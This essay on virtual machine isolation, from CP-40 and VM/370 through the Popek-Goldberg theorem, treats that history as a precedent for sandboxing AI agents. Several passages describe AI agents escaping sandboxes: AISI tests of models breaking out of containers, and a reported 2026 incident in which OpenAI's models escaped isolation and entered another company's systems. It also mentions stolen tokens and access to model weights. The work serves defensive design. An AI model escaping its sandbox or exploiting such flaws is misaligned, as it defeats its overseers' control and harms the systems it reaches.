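# Virtual machine isolation since CP-40 as a precedent for sandboxing AI agents

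## Virtual machines, AI agents and what isolation is meant to guarantee

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that can run an unmodified operating system. IBM's Cambridge Scientific Center built CP-40, the first system to simulate an entire computer, in the mid-1960s, and data centres and cloud services still depend on the technique. Developers now also use it to contain AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act over many steps without a person approving each one. It may edit files, install software or call other services, and it can do damage by mistake or because someone has planted hostile instructions in the material it reads. Virtual machines are an obvious precedent for containing agents because they have kept programs apart for about sixty years. How useful the precedent is depends on what the designers of virtual machines set out to guarantee, and on how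 closely an agent resembles the programs they had in mind.

### Monitor, guest and host

The monitor, also called a hypervisor, is the program that creates virtual machines and shares the real machine among them. The guest is the software running inside a virtual machine. The host is the real machine together with the software that runs the guests.

Seawright and MacKinnon (1979), in *VM/370*, describe IBM's commercial descendant of CP-40, a mainframe system that gave each user what appeared to be a complete computer, including input and output devices. Users could choose which operating system to load on it. A company changing operating systems could keep running the old one in one virtual machine while programmers tested converted programs under the new one in another. The monitor itself could also run as a guest. Engineers at the Cambridge centre loaded an experimental copy of it into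 a virtual machine and started further guests under that copy, while the real monitor treated the whole arrangement as one virtual machine.

None of this required changes to the guest. Its instructions run directly on the real processor until it attempts one that would affect the whole machine, such as starting a disk transfer. The monitor then takes over and produces the expected result for the guest. Common Criteria's *Protection Profile for Virtualization*, a set of security requirements for such products, refers to isolation and "the appearance of exclusive control" over computing resources. The guest's operating system manages what appear to be its own memory and disks in the ordinary way, but the monitor controls the real ones.

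In *Security Recommendations for Server-based Hypervisor Platforms*, written for the US standards agency NIST, Chandramouli (2018) explains that some monitors run directly on the hardware and others on top of an ordinary operating system. The second arrangement enlarges the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the isolation to hold.

### Containers and sandboxes

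Containers also isolate programs, but they share the host's kernel, whereas a virtual machine brings its own. The kernel is the core program of an operating system. It has full rights over the hardware, and other programs must go through it to get files, memory and network connections. A container is a set of ordinary programs packaged with the files they need. The host's kernel shows them only part of the system, such as a private file tree and a private list of running programs. According to Docker's *Use containers to Build, Share and Run your applications*, containers take up less space because they virtualise the operating system instead of the hardware. Microsoft uses the name "container" for both designs. Its *What is Docker?* explains that a Windows Server Container shares a kernel with its host and every other container there, while a Hyper-V Container runs inside its own small virtual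 machine. Developers build the images for both in the same way.

A bug in the shared kernel exposes every container on the machine at once, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) notes in the background to its own system for running agents in virtual machines. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for securing agents on the container platform Kubernetes, treats one kernel flaw as sufficient for escape. A program that takes over a virtual machine's kernel controls only that guest and would still have to get past the monitor to escape.

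Developers have built several designs between containers and conventional virtual machines. gVisor runs a second kernel as an ordinary program between the container and the host's kernel, so fewer requests reach the host's kernel. Kata Containers gives each container a lightweight virtual machine. Firecracker, a monitor written for short cloud jobs, creates microVMs, which are virtual machines with only a few simple devices. Having few devices reduces the attack surface, the part of the trusted computing base that a guest can send input to.

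An agent's sandbox is the restricted environment in which its commands run, whatever the mechanism. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, sorts the mechanisms by where the boundary lies: at a kernel shared with the host, inside a programming language's runtime, or around a separate kernel. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) says that a sandbox should set limits such as a restricted view of the files, bounded network access and no credentials unless someone grants them explicitly. It also says that the sandbox must mediate every relevant effect. IronClaw, an agent system that the paper examines, runs a tool inside a restricted runtime when the agent calls it directly, but not when the call goes through a separate tool server.

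### Where the agent is

An agent usually has three parts, which run in different places. The model runs on servers built for that purpose, often those of the company that trained it. A program called the harness relays the model's requests to the sandbox, which carries them out.

In one step of an agent's work, the harness sends the model the task and the history so far. The model returns text, which may contain a request to use a tool, such as running a command or changing a file. The harness passes the request to the sandbox, collects the output, adds it to the history and calls the model again. In the hosted service that Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes, the harness and sandbox are connected by a single function that takes a tool's name and an input and returns a string of text. Inspect, the testing framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also separates the harness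 from the sandbox. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published in August 2025, explains that Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it at the model's request.

Not every developer puts the boundary there. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* notes that running the harness inside the sandbox can be convenient for prototypes, though this puts the controlling program inside the same boundary as the commands it is supposed to control. Anthropic began with everything in a single container. Code that the model wrote ran beside the credentials for other services, so an attacker could get at them by planting an instruction that led the model to read its own environment. The company then moved the harness out of the container and put the credentials where the sandbox cannot reach them. The change also cut the median delay before the first output by roughly 60%, because a session no longer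 had to wait for a container before the model could start.

Even when the harness runs outside the sandbox, some of an agent's tools may not run inside it. In Inspect, cutting a container off from the network affects only the programs inside that container. A web search tool runs outside the container and keeps its network access, as AISI's *Sandboxing* warns.

On CP-40 and VM/370 in the 1960s and 1970s, the virtual machine contained a guest's program, operating system and working memory, so destroying the virtual machine stopped the program. An AI agent's sandbox, by contrast, usually contains only the environment in which the agent acts. In Anthropic's service, if the container fails, the harness reports the failure to the model as a tool error, and the model can request a new container and continue.

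An agent that escapes its sandbox therefore gains access to more files, more credentials and more of the network, but not necessarily to its own model. To copy itself, it would also need its weights, the numbers produced in training that determine how it behaves, which are stored on other servers behind other controls. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their isolation during tests and entered another company's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) then listed tighter control of access to model weights as a separate measure from more isolated sandboxes. Because the model runs separately, operators can also stop an escaped agent from making new decisions by having the harness stop calling the model, though any program the agent has already started may keep running.

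I would not take too much comfort from this.

Anthropic points out that stolen access tokens can let an attacker open new, unrestricted sessions. The attacker can then run more copies of the agent without access to the weights. The separation between model and tools also disappears when someone runs a downloadable model on the same machine as its tools.

### Five guarantees

People often ask for isolation as if it were a single property. It is easier to test as five:

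1. Memory separation: a guest cannot read or change the memory of another guest or of the monitor.
2. Control: the monitor keeps control of the real machine, whatever the guest executes.
3. Device access: a guest reaches disks, networks and other devices only through the monitor.
4. Confinement: a program can pass information only along authorised paths.
5. Harmless permissions: the actions that an operator permits do no harm.

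Engineers built virtual machines for the first three, and VM/370 had a mechanism for each. Every virtual machine had its own address space, with its own tables for translating the guest's memory addresses into real ones. Guests ran without supervisor rights on the real processor, so trying to run a privileged instruction interrupted the guest and handed control to the monitor. The monitor also started all input and output. It could divide a real disk into "minidisks", each of which looked like a complete disk to its guest, and it stopped any guest from reaching beyond its own.

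These three guarantees depend on one another. Many modern devices can read and write memory without going through the processor, so a flaw in the control of device access can also break memory separation. Chandramouli notes that the monitor must govern this access too to keep the guests separate.

Confinement came later as a goal. Seawright and MacKinnon claim a high degree of isolation for virtual machines unless the guests use certain authorised communication interfaces. Their paper does not discuss covert channels, which are paths not meant for communication that two cooperating programs use to pass information. Chandramouli's list of five baseline functions for a modern monitor does not mention them either. Full confinement remains hard to achieve. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) place an agent and its supervising program in two confidential virtual machines, whose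 memory the processor protects even from the host's monitor. They remove the host from the agent's ordinary file and network traffic, but do not claim to eliminate every timing or covert channel.

Nobody promised the fifth guarantee, that a guest would not misuse the access it was given. VM/370's monitor kept a guest within its minidisk, but a guest with write access could erase everything on that minidisk, and the monitor would correctly carry out the request. A monitor handles disk writes and network packets but has no information about their purpose. In 2026, Abdollahi and colleagues likewise excluded from their guarantees the misuse of remote services that the agent has authority to use.

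The omission mattered less in 1979, because a time-sharing user who wiped a private minidisk mostly hurt themselves. An agent is useful because of its permitted interfaces, meaning the network addresses, file stores, credentials and tools that its operator lets it use. These often give it access to other people's code, messages or money.

### What would make the precedent workable

An isolation guarantee from the history of virtual machines applies to AI agents only if it holds against a guest that searches for flaws, and only if enforcing it leaves the agent useful.

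The early systems faced a milder test of isolation than AI agents pose. Seawright and MacKinnon recommend VM/370 for sensitive data and describe its passwords for users and minidisks, but they say the value of separate address spaces is in limiting the effects of software failure. An agent can search for a weakness and try again if the first attempt fails, whereas a failing program finds one only by chance.

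AISI measured this ability in *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, published in March 2026. Its researchers gave models 18 tasks that required breaking out of a container, and ran each container inside a hardened virtual machine so that an escape would do no damage. The models often escaped when the container had a common configuration mistake. The largest models also solved some harder tasks, though none solved the hardest, which AISI estimated would take an experienced professional one to two hours. Models succeeded more often when they could use more computation. Every escape relied on a publicly known flaw, but in the July 2026 incident OpenAI's agents found and used previously unknown flaws.

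OpenAI had run its tests in containers. According to its August 2026 technical report, it now requires sandboxes based on virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted model code, with two independent layers of network control around them. The company explicitly plans for any single layer to fail, including the virtual machine.

Virtual machines drew complaints about performance from the start. On VM/370, the monitor's work lowered the throughput of batch jobs and lengthened response times, and IBM added special hardware to recover some of the loss. For agents, the delay at start-up matters more, because an agent may need a fresh environment in the middle of a task. Full virtual machines often take tens of seconds to start, which *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) calls too slow for an agent that acts, looks at the result and acts again. Firecracker's microVMs start in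 the low hundreds of milliseconds, according to *Tracekit Box*, which removes most of this objection. Designs with stronger isolation still reduce performance. On a development board that approximates the intended hardware, Airlock lost less than 15% of file system performance but half or more of network bandwidth, which Abdollahi and colleagues expect to have a limited effect on typical agent tasks.

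The larger drawback of sandboxes may be that they limit what an agent can do. AISI built its own toolkit partly because existing sandboxes could, for example, run Python code safely but cut the agent off from the internet or from files. Inconvenience also affects whether people use a sandbox at all. *SideKernel* reports, on anecdotal evidence, that most users of AI coding agents run them directly on their own machines, without a sandbox.

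## How CP-40 kept its virtual machines apart

IBM's Cambridge Scientific Center built CP-40 to measure how System/360 software behaved under virtual memory, and to give its own staff a time-sharing system. Virtual memory lets a program use more memory than the machine can spare by keeping the idle parts on disk. Time-sharing lets many people at terminals use one computer at once. Protection against hostile programs was not an aim. Varian (1997), in *VM and the VM Community*, reprints the official objectives from a May 1966 project report. They cover data on how programs run, better machine structures, a computer system for the Center and research on a new kind of memory, but not security.

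According to Varian, the Center's research objectives were genuine, but it stressed them partly to disguise a project that ran against company strategy. IBM had announced its System/360 computers in April 1964 without the address hardware that time-sharing needed, and MIT then chose another company's machine for its next system. IBM's official response was TSS, a time-sharing system that a separate group was developing in New York State. Norman Rasmussen, who ran the Cambridge center, doubted that TSS would work. There was also real research to do. In *CP/40*, a 1982 talk about the project, Comeau recalls that IBM had committed itself to virtual memory with no successful experience of it. The Ferranti Atlas, a British machine that already had virtual memory, worked badly, and nobody setting IBM's direction knew why.

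Comeau, a systems engineer, and Bob Creasy, the project's leader, worked out the design in the last week of 1964. They gave each user a complete simulated System/360 and used IBM's published manual for the real machine as its specification. Creasy explains in *The Origin of the VM/370 Time-sharing System* (1981) that the main reason was compatibility. He expected programmers to write many operating systems for the new machines, and the instruction set was the one interface they would all share. Comeau adds that a clean division of the work appealed to the group because its members had strong wills and opinions. One team wrote the monitor and another wrote CMS, a simple single-user operating system for the guests. When the CMS team wanted to know what the monitor team was doing, they were told to read the manual.

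Most early time-sharing systems kept users apart by limiting what they could run, for example by offering only certain languages through an interpreter. Creasy says that none of these systems could safely run a program that, like an operating system, manipulated every feature of the machine. People who wrote operating systems had to book the whole computer, usually at night or at weekends. CP-40 gave each of them a virtual machine that they could crash without disrupting other users. Its guests were not hostile, but some were unfinished operating systems that might attempt any instruction, so the monitor could not rely on them to behave correctly.

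Sources differ on when CP-40 began operating and on its capacity. Creasy says it became operational in 1966, while Varian and SHARE (2017), the association of IBM mainframe users, date production use to January 1967. Both dates are probably right, since Varian describes the start of a regular user schedule. SHARE gives the capacity as 12 virtual machines and Varian as 14. Comeau gives it as 15 users, and *A time-sharing system using an associative memory* (Lindquist, Seeber and Comeau, 1966) gives the same figure. The isolation worked the same way whichever figure is correct.

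### Separating memory

The real machine had 256K of memory, which the hardware treated as 64 blocks of 4,096 bytes. According to Varian, every virtual machine also had 256K. Fourteen of them could therefore use 3,584K in total, and the monitor took up some of the real 256K. At any moment, most of a virtual machine's memory had to be on disk, and the parts in real memory could be in any of the blocks.

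The designers divided each guest's memory into pages of the same size as the blocks. They then needed a fast way for the hardware to find whether a page was in real memory and, if so, where. Comeau's solution was an associative array, which, unlike ordinary memory, is searched by content and returns the position of the match. The array had 64 words, one for each block of real memory, and each word held a user number joined to a page number to identify the page in that block. Engineers placed the array between the memory and the part of the processor that produces addresses.

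A reference to memory then went as follows:

1. Before a guest ran, the monitor loaded that guest's user number into the array's search register and switched translation on.
2. The guest's program produced an 18-bit address. The top 6 bits gave the page number, from 0 to 63, and the other 12 gave the offset, which is the position within the page.
3. The array compared the user number and page number with all 64 of its words.
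4. If a word matched, its position in the array became the top 6 bits of the real address. The offset stayed the same.
5. If no word matched, the machine interrupted the guest and handed control to the monitor.

Suppose that user 5 refers to page 3, offset 2,684. In the guest's own numbering this is address 3 × 4,096 + 2,684 = 14,972. Word 41 of the array holds "user 5, page 3", so the page is in block 41, and the real address is 41 × 4,096 + 2,684 = 170,620. If user 2 gives the same address, word 41 does not match, because it has the wrong user number. User 2 may have a page 3 of its own in memory, say in block 17, while user 9's page 3 is still on disk. The one address then has three different results:

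| Guest running | Address it gives | Matching word | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 5 | 14,972 | 41 | Real address 170,620 |
| User 2 | 14,972 | 17 | Real address 72,316 |
| User 9 | 14,972 | None | Interrupt to the monitor |

A guest could choose the page and offset of an address but not the user number. All 64 page numbers referred to the guest's own pages, so it could not express an address in another guest's memory. Nor could it address the monitor's memory, provided that the monitor never put a guest's user number in the words for its own blocks.

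The interrupt is routine for user 9. The monitor chooses a block to reuse, preferring one that no program has used recently, and saves its contents if they have changed. It reads user 9's page 3 into the block, writes "user 9, page 3" into the matching word of the array and lets the guest try again. Comeau explains that finding a block was quite fast because the array recorded whether a program had used or changed each one. Translation did not slow the machine, because the Model 40's memory cycle had enough slack to fit it in.

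All the pages an instruction used also had to be in memory before it could finish. Dick Bayles, one of the monitor's programmers, told Varian that the engineers added steps for this to the machine's microcode, the built-in low-level program that carries out each instruction. The Model 40 stored its microcode as wiring on plastic sheets the size of punched cards, and the team corrected it by punching new holes in the sheets. The sheets were as much a part of the trusted computing base as the monitor, because a mistake in either could have broken the separation between virtual machines.

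The array switched off whenever an interrupt occurred, so the monitor worked with real addresses and could reach all of memory. The monitor needed that access to move pages for all the guests, but this meant that the memory hardware gave no protection against the monitor's own errors.

Because each block had only one word, it had one owner at a time, which made accidental sharing unlikely and deliberate sharing awkward. Comeau says that to let several guests use a block, the monitor would have had to keep changing its entry or give it a special number that matched every user, with no way to admit only some. Later IBM machines dropped the design because each cell of the original array cost 35 times as much as a conventional memory cell. They used tables that belong to the running program and list where its pages are. Two guests' tables can point to the same block, which makes sharing easier,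 but the monitor has to avoid pointing them there by mistake.

### Separating privilege

Memory separation would have failed if a guest could turn the array off. Translation was switched on and off in the program status word, a register that also determines which interrupts the processor accepts and how much authority the running program has. The monitor therefore had to deny guests access to that register, even though an operating system changes it constantly.

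System/360 already had the means to keep virtual machines apart. Its processor ran in either supervisor state or problem state, and ordinary programs ran in problem state. Creasy describes the instructions available in problem state as harmless to other programs. If a program in problem state attempted a privileged instruction, the processor blocked it and transferred control to a program chosen in advance. On an ordinary System/360, that program was the operating system. On CP-40, it was the monitor, and every guest ran in problem state, including its operating system.

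An operating system uses the Set System Mask instruction, for example, to tell the processor which interrupts to accept, and may block them briefly during delicate work. If a guest could do this on the real processor, it could block the timer interrupt that lets the monitor regain control. IBM's *CP-67 Program Logic Manual* (1971), written for maintainers of CP-40's successor, documents what happens instead when a guest issues the instruction.

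When the guest reaches the instruction, the processor does not execute it, but stores the current program status word and enters the monitor's interrupt routine. The routine reads a code that gives the cause, which might be a missing page, an attempt at input or output, or some other privileged instruction. It saves the guest's registers and then checks whether the guest was running its operating system or an application. On a real machine the operating system could execute Set System Mask but an application could not, and the simulation has to preserve that difference. The monitor therefore keeps a virtual program status word for each guest, which records in memory the state the guest's processor would be in if it were real. If the record shows supervisor state, the monitor simulates the instruction. Otherwise it passes the interrupt to the guest's operating system, as the hardware would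 have done.

To simulate the instruction, the monitor translates the address of the new mask, fetches the mask and stores it in the virtual program status word. The mask on the real processor does not change. The dispatcher routine then looks for waiting interrupts, chooses which guest to run next and later restarts this one at the following instruction. The guest runs as if it had masked its interrupts, but the monitor can still interrupt it.

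This technique, called trap and emulate, works only if every instruction that could change or reveal the real machine's state causes an interrupt. Without the interrupt, the monitor can't substitute a simulated result. Theorists later formalized this requirement.

The virtual machine copied a real System/360 exactly, except in its timing. The team discovered this when they first tried to start OS/360, IBM's main operating system for the range, as a guest. Part of its start-up code depended on timing, which broke System/360's design rules, and the programmers had to devise a two-stage simulation to get past it. IBM's *Operating Systems in a Virtual Machine* (1971) still excluded guests with timing dependencies from CP-67. It also explained how an operating system could detect whether it was running in a virtual machine, by testing for a clock device that the monitor supplied, so the isolation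 did not rely on hiding the virtual machine from its guest.

### Input and output

Address translation restricted only the processor's access to memory. System/360 also had channels, separate processing units that moved data between memory and devices such as disks. Creasy records that the channels operated independently of the address translation hardware, and that his team solved this difficulty "by programming and some restriction".

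To use a device, an operating system wrote a channel program, a list of commands that included the memory addresses for the data. It then issued a Start I/O instruction, and the channel ran the program by itself. Suppose that user 5's guest wants to read 2,000 bytes from disk into its address 14,972. The channel has no access to the array, so it would treat 14,972 as a real address. That address is in block 3, which might contain another guest's page or part of the monitor, and the channel would overwrite it. Even an ordinary disk read by a correct operating system could cause this damage.

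The programming part of the solution depends on Start I/O being privileged. When a guest issues the instruction, an interrupt passes control to the monitor before the channel receives anything, and the monitor substitutes its own channel program. Varian confirms that CP-40 controlled access to disks by translating channel programs, and IBM's manual describes the procedure for CP-67. The monitor scans the guest's channel program to work out how much space the translated version will need, then builds that version with real addresses.

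The monitor may also have to change the lengths. In the example, only 1,412 bytes are left in page 3 after offset 2,684, and the guest's page 4 could be anywhere in real memory. If it is in block 12, the monitor replaces the single command with two, one transferring 1,412 bytes to real address 170,620 and the other transferring the remaining 588 to real address 49,152. A single command would have continued the transfer into block 42, even if that block belonged to another virtual machine.

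The monitor also locks the pages in memory until the transfer ends. Without the lock, it might give block 41 to another guest while the channel was still writing to it. For a minidisk, the monitor shifts the disk positions by a fixed amount and enforces a boundary. Afterward, it converts the channel's report back into the guest's terms, unlocks the pages and discards the translated list.

The restriction concerned channel programs that changed while they ran. Some System/360 software read data from disk straight into a later command of the same channel program. The monitor had already copied the program by then, so the change would alter the guest's original but not the copy that the channel was following. IBM told customers that guests must not use such programs, except for a widely used OS/360 file method, whose particular sequences CP-67 could recognise and handle with optional code.

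The separation was therefore weaker for devices than for the processor. Hardware checked every address that a guest's instructions used, so the monitor only had to keep the array correct. Devices had no such check, and long, complicated software had to translate every command correctly. When a team later tried to break into VM/370, most of the flaws it found were in input and output.

### Three levels on a two-level machine

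Comeau thought the project's most significant result was recognizing that a system running several jobs at once divides naturally into three levels of privilege. At level 0, the control program allocates the machine's resources among the jobs. Level 1 provides what a single job needs, such as starting and stopping, interpreting commands and managing files. Level 2 is the application. In CP-40, the three levels were the monitor, the guest's operating system and the user's program.

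The hardware had only two privilege levels, supervisor state and problem state. The monitor ran in supervisor state, and the guest's operating system and applications had to share problem state. The monitor maintained the distinction between them in software, so it needed a virtual program status word for every guest. Even a routine request from an application to its own operating system went first to the monitor, which passed it back to the guest. Comeau argued that hardware with three levels would make the monitor much simpler and shorten the work at each step. In 1982 he knew of no machine built that way.

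The extra work slowed jobs down. IBM found that they took from 1.4 to more than 4 times as long when OS/360 ran under CP-67 as when it ran alone on a similar machine. Input and output accounted for much of the monitor's work because the monitor had to translate every channel program, whereas it could pass an application's request back to its operating system with little work.

CMS hardly used the boundary between level 1 and level 2. Creasy explains that it protected its core against accidental damage, but user programs otherwise had full control of the virtual machine and could modify the operating system or issue privileged instructions. The designers accepted this because each CMS machine had one user and the monitor would contain any damage. Operators accept the same risk when they give an AI agent full administrator's rights inside a virtual machine, because isolation then depends entirely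 on level 0.

Comeau said that using a complete System/360 as the interface provided "a high level of integrity and security" but made sharing programs and data somewhat difficult. Both effects arose because virtual machines, like real computers, did not share memory or disks unless someone connected them. Users had to exchange files through the monitor, either by sharing a disk or by "punching" a file on a simulated card punch for another user to load from a simulated card reader. Creasy regarded this as a strength, since the monitor specified and controlled every connection. Comeau was less satisfied, and said that nobody had yet found an elegant way to share data between virtual machines.

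### From CP-40 to VM/370

CP-40 ran only on the one modified Model 40. In September 1966 the Cambridge programmers began converting it for the System/360 Model 67, a production machine with its own address translation hardware. They had no Model 67, so they changed CP-40 to simulate one and developed the new monitor, CP-67, on the simulated machine. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory was using CP-67 daily by April 1967, and it eventually ran on 44 machines, according to Varian. IBM's *VM History and Heritage* dates the announcement of VM/370, the first official product in the line, to 2 August 1972. By 1981 more than 2,500 CP and CMS systems were in operation, by Creasy's count. The present descendant of VM/370 is z/VM.

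In CP-67, the hardware manual no longer described everything that passed between guest and monitor. System/360 had a maintenance instruction called Diagnose, which CP-67 could neither simulate nor safely let a guest execute. Since it trapped anyway, the programmers used it to let guests call the monitor directly. In release 3.1, CMS began using it for disk transfers, which improved performance dramatically but meant that CMS could no longer run on a real machine. IBM let only users with special privileges make the call that stopped the entire system and the one that read the monitor's own memory. Comeau complained that programmers had added such functions without appreciating the three levels.

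Creasy wrote in 1981 that a virtual machine "cannot be compromised by the operation of any other virtual machine". His example was a payroll job, which would be unharmed by another user's experiments in a separate virtual machine. He describes the mechanisms behind this claim but reports no attempt to defeat them, and he says that the paper is a history and not a critical study. If the monitor and the hardware are free of errors, the mechanisms do protect the payroll job from a faulty guest, which cannot address the job's memory, take over the processor or send a disk transfer to the wrong place. He gives no evidence about a guest that deliberately looks for errors in the monitor or the hardware.

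He also wrote that there were no hidden relationships between systems in separate virtual machines. This was not quite true, because the guests competed for the same real memory. One afternoon the Model 40 stopped responding, and John Harmon, who led the work on CMS, went to the machine room with some colleagues and found the disks extremely busy. The guests needed more pages than would fit in memory, and the monitor was spending its time moving them in and out. This is now called thrashing, and Comeau later concluded that it had been the Atlas's basic problem. A guest could not read or change another's data in this way, but it could slow the others down.

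CP-67's first version could not control it either. When someone logged on, the system set aside space for their whole virtual machine on a fast drum if there was room, and otherwise on disk. Varian reports that users began coming to work earlier and earlier to get a place on the drum.

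## When a monitor stays in control, and the argument for two layers

CP-40 could safely run an unfinished operating system because System/360 interrupted every instruction that might have given a guest control of the real machine. Many other computers of the period let some of these instructions run without interruption. In *Architectural Principles for Virtual Computer Systems*, Goldberg (1973) blamed unsuitable hardware for the small number of virtual machine systems and derived empirical rules for telling which computers could support a monitor. A year later, Goldberg and Gerald Popek, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), published a theorem that gives a condition under which a monitor can keep control of the real machine whatever its guests execute.

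### Three properties of a monitor

Popek and Goldberg describe a virtual machine as an efficient, isolated duplicate of a real one. A control program counts as a monitor only if it has three properties:

1. Equivalence: a program behaves under the monitor as it would on the bare machine, except for differences in timing and in the resources available.
2. Efficiency: the processor executes all harmless instructions directly, without involving the monitor.
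3. Resource control: a program cannot change which resources it has, and any attempt to do so brings in the monitor.

The efficiency requirement rules out simulators that work through a guest's program one instruction at a time. A simulator keeps control easily because the guest's instructions never run directly on the processor, but it is slow. It is harder to keep control while letting the guest run at nearly full speed.

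Resource control must hold for any program, including an AI agent that searches for flaws. Where the theorem applies, no sequence of instructions will let an agent escape, however many it tries. The risk comes from the theorem's assumptions and from anything it doesn't cover.

### Sensitive and privileged instructions

The proof uses a simplified computer with four components: memory, a processor state (supervisor or problem), a program counter that gives the next instruction, and a relocation-bounds register. The register holds two numbers, which give the start and length of the running program's memory. It serves the same purpose as CP-40's associative array but is cruder. If a guest's memory begins at location 200 and is 300 locations long, the guest's address 50 becomes real address 250, and any guest address of 300 or above causes an interrupt.

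An instruction is privileged if it causes an interrupt in problem state but not in supervisor state, with everything else the same. Some processors ignore certain instructions in problem state. Popek and Goldberg do not count these as privileged, because without an interrupt the monitor cannot detect that the guest attempted one.

An instruction is sensitive if it could disrupt the virtual machine. Some sensitive instructions can change the processor's state or the relocation-bounds register, as an instruction that loads a new program status word does on System/360. Others give results that depend on the processor's state or on where the program sits in real memory. The System/360 Model 67 had an instruction that returned a real address, which would differ from the one the guest expected. All other instructions are called innocuous.

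Whether an instruction is privileged depends on how the processor handles it, while whether it is sensitive depends on what it could change or reveal. The theorem connects the two. On a conventional computer of that generation, a monitor can be built if

sensitive instructions ⊆ privileged instructions,

meaning that every sensitive instruction is also privileged. A hardware designer can check this from the machine's manual.

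Suppose the guest in the example tries to run an application in 50 of its own locations, starting at its address 100, by loading the register with (100, 50). If the instruction is privileged, it causes an interrupt that gives the monitor control. The monitor checks that the request fits within the guest's 300 locations and loads (300, 50) instead, since the guest's address 100 is really at 300. If the processor executed the instruction as written, the application would get real locations 100 to 149, which belong to the monitor. If the processor ignored it, the monitor would be safe, but the application would run with the wrong boundaries and the guest would malfunction.

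### Why the condition is enough

Popek and Goldberg prove the theorem by describing a monitor that would work. Its dispatcher receives every interrupt, its allocator assigns resources, and a separate interpreter routine simulates each privileged instruction. CP-40 used this method, which is called trap and emulate.

Two of the properties follow almost immediately. The monitor is efficient because innocuous instructions run directly. It has resource control because any instruction that could change memory allocation is sensitive and therefore privileged, so it causes an interrupt.

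Equivalence takes more work. Let S be a state of the bare machine, and let f(S) be the matching state of the machine with the monitor present. If the monitor occupies the first k locations, f moves the guest's memory up by k, adds k to the starting point in the register and puts the processor in problem state. The monitor keeps a note of the state that the guest believes the processor to be in. For each instruction i, the proof has to show that

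f(i(S)) = i′(f(S)),

where i′ is whatever happens under the monitor when the guest issues i. In words, running the instruction on the bare machine and then translating the result gives the same state as translating first and then running the instruction under the monitor.

If i is innocuous, i′ is the same instruction. By definition, its result does not depend on the processor's state or the program's position in memory, and f changes nothing else that could affect the result. If i is sensitive, it causes an interrupt, and i′ is the monitor's simulation of i. The interrupt preserves the guest's memory and saves its program counter and register, so the interpreter has all the information it needs to simulate i.

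Such an interpreter always exists because the machine has a finite number of states. In the worst case, a programmer could make a table that lists every possible state and the state that should follow it. The table would be impractically large for a real computer, and Popek and Goldberg use it only to prove that an interpreter is possible.

The last step extends the result from single instructions to whole programs. Suppose that it holds for a sequence t, so that f(t(S)) = t′(f(S)). Adding one more instruction gives

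f(i(t(S))) = i′(f(t(S))) = i′(t′(f(S))),

so it holds for the longer sequence as well, and by induction for any finite sequence.

A second theorem follows easily: a monitor that does not depend on timing can run as a guest under a copy of itself, as the experimental copy of VM/370 did at Cambridge. Goldberg writes that his thesis research began when G. H. Mealy, a member of his committee, asked whether CP-67 could run a virtual version of its own computer.

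### A computer that fails the condition

Popek and Goldberg's example of failure is the PDP-10, a Digital Equipment Corporation computer. An operating system on the PDP-10 uses the instruction JRST 1 to return to problem state when it hands the processor to an application. The instruction is sensitive because it changes the processor's state, but it does not cause an interrupt when a program issues it in problem state.

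Under a monitor, the guest's operating system already runs in problem state. When it issues JRST 1, the monitor gets no interrupt, so its record still shows the guest in supervisor state, and it keeps treating the application's instructions as if they came from the operating system. The guest no longer behaves as it would on a real PDP-10. Its internal protection fails first, while the monitor still controls the real machine.

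A hybrid monitor gets round the problem but is slower, because it runs applications directly but interprets every instruction that the guest's operating system issues. It needs only those instructions that are sensitive in problem state to be privileged, a weaker condition that the PDP-10 meets. Popek and Goldberg also point out that their main condition is sufficient but not necessary. A machine whose instructions reveal a program's real position in memory might still support a monitor if the monitor sat at the top of memory and the guest at the bottom, where the guest would be if it ran without a monitor.

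Decades later, Intel's Pentium processors had sensitive instructions that did not interrupt. One of them loads a register that includes the switch for accepting interrupts, and in problem state the processor silently ignored any change to that switch. Intel and AMD eventually added hardware support for monitors, which *Security and Performance Trade-Offs in I/O Operations for Virtual Machine Monitors* (Karger and Safford, 2008) describes as an extra level of privilege beneath the operating system's. This is close to the third level that Comeau wanted in 1982.

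### What the theorem leaves out

The equivalence requirement does not cover timing, because the monitor's interventions take time and other guests compete for the same machine. A guest can therefore learn something about its neighbours by measuring delays, and two guests may be able to communicate through them. A monitor can allow both and still satisfy the theorem.

The exception for resources is also wider than it looks. A guest may get less memory than it asks for, since the monitor takes up space, and Popek and Goldberg treat the virtual machine as a smaller version of the real one. Memory is the only resource in their model. They note that a monitor could therefore let a guest execute the instruction that halts the computer, which would be unacceptable with several guests sharing it. Their theorem also does not rule out one guest starving another, as happened on CP-40 when the disks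 were thrashing.

The model's largest omission is input and output. It has no devices, no instructions for operating them and no interrupts from them. Popek and Goldberg expected these to be easy to add, which was reasonable on IBM's mainframes, where the monitor could intercept every transfer at Start I/O.

They also pointed to a machine that resembled their model, the PDP-11, on which programs operate devices by reading and writing particular memory locations. But Karger and Safford recount that when a team at UCLA built a monitor for it, almost any unprivileged instruction could affect a device, so the team needed special hardware to generate the missing interrupts. The devices were also poorly standardised, so a single method of translating requests, like the one for mainframe channel programs, was not enough.

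Finally, the proof assumes that the monitor's routines are correct. It shows that a correct monitor can exist on a suitable machine, but not that a particular monitor has no bugs. Rhode (1975), of the research organisation MITRE, took up this problem in *Secure Multilevel Virtual Computer Systems* for the US Air Force, which wanted to process data of different secrecy levels on one computer. Rhode divided the task into verifying that the design enforced the access rules and then verifying that the code matched the design. The Air Force project had not yet established procedures for the second part.

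Rhode thought the work would be easier for a monitor than for an operating system, because a monitor is smaller and its rules are simpler, but warned that the "seemingly complete isolation" of virtual machines was no reason to skip it. A small program has fewer errors, but it still has some. Rhode also did not accept failed break-in attempts as proof of security, since the next attacker might succeed. The same caution applies to tests in which an AI agent tries to escape and fails. They give some evidence about what that agent can do with the tools and time it had, but much less about whether the monitor has a flaw.

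### Two mechanisms instead of one

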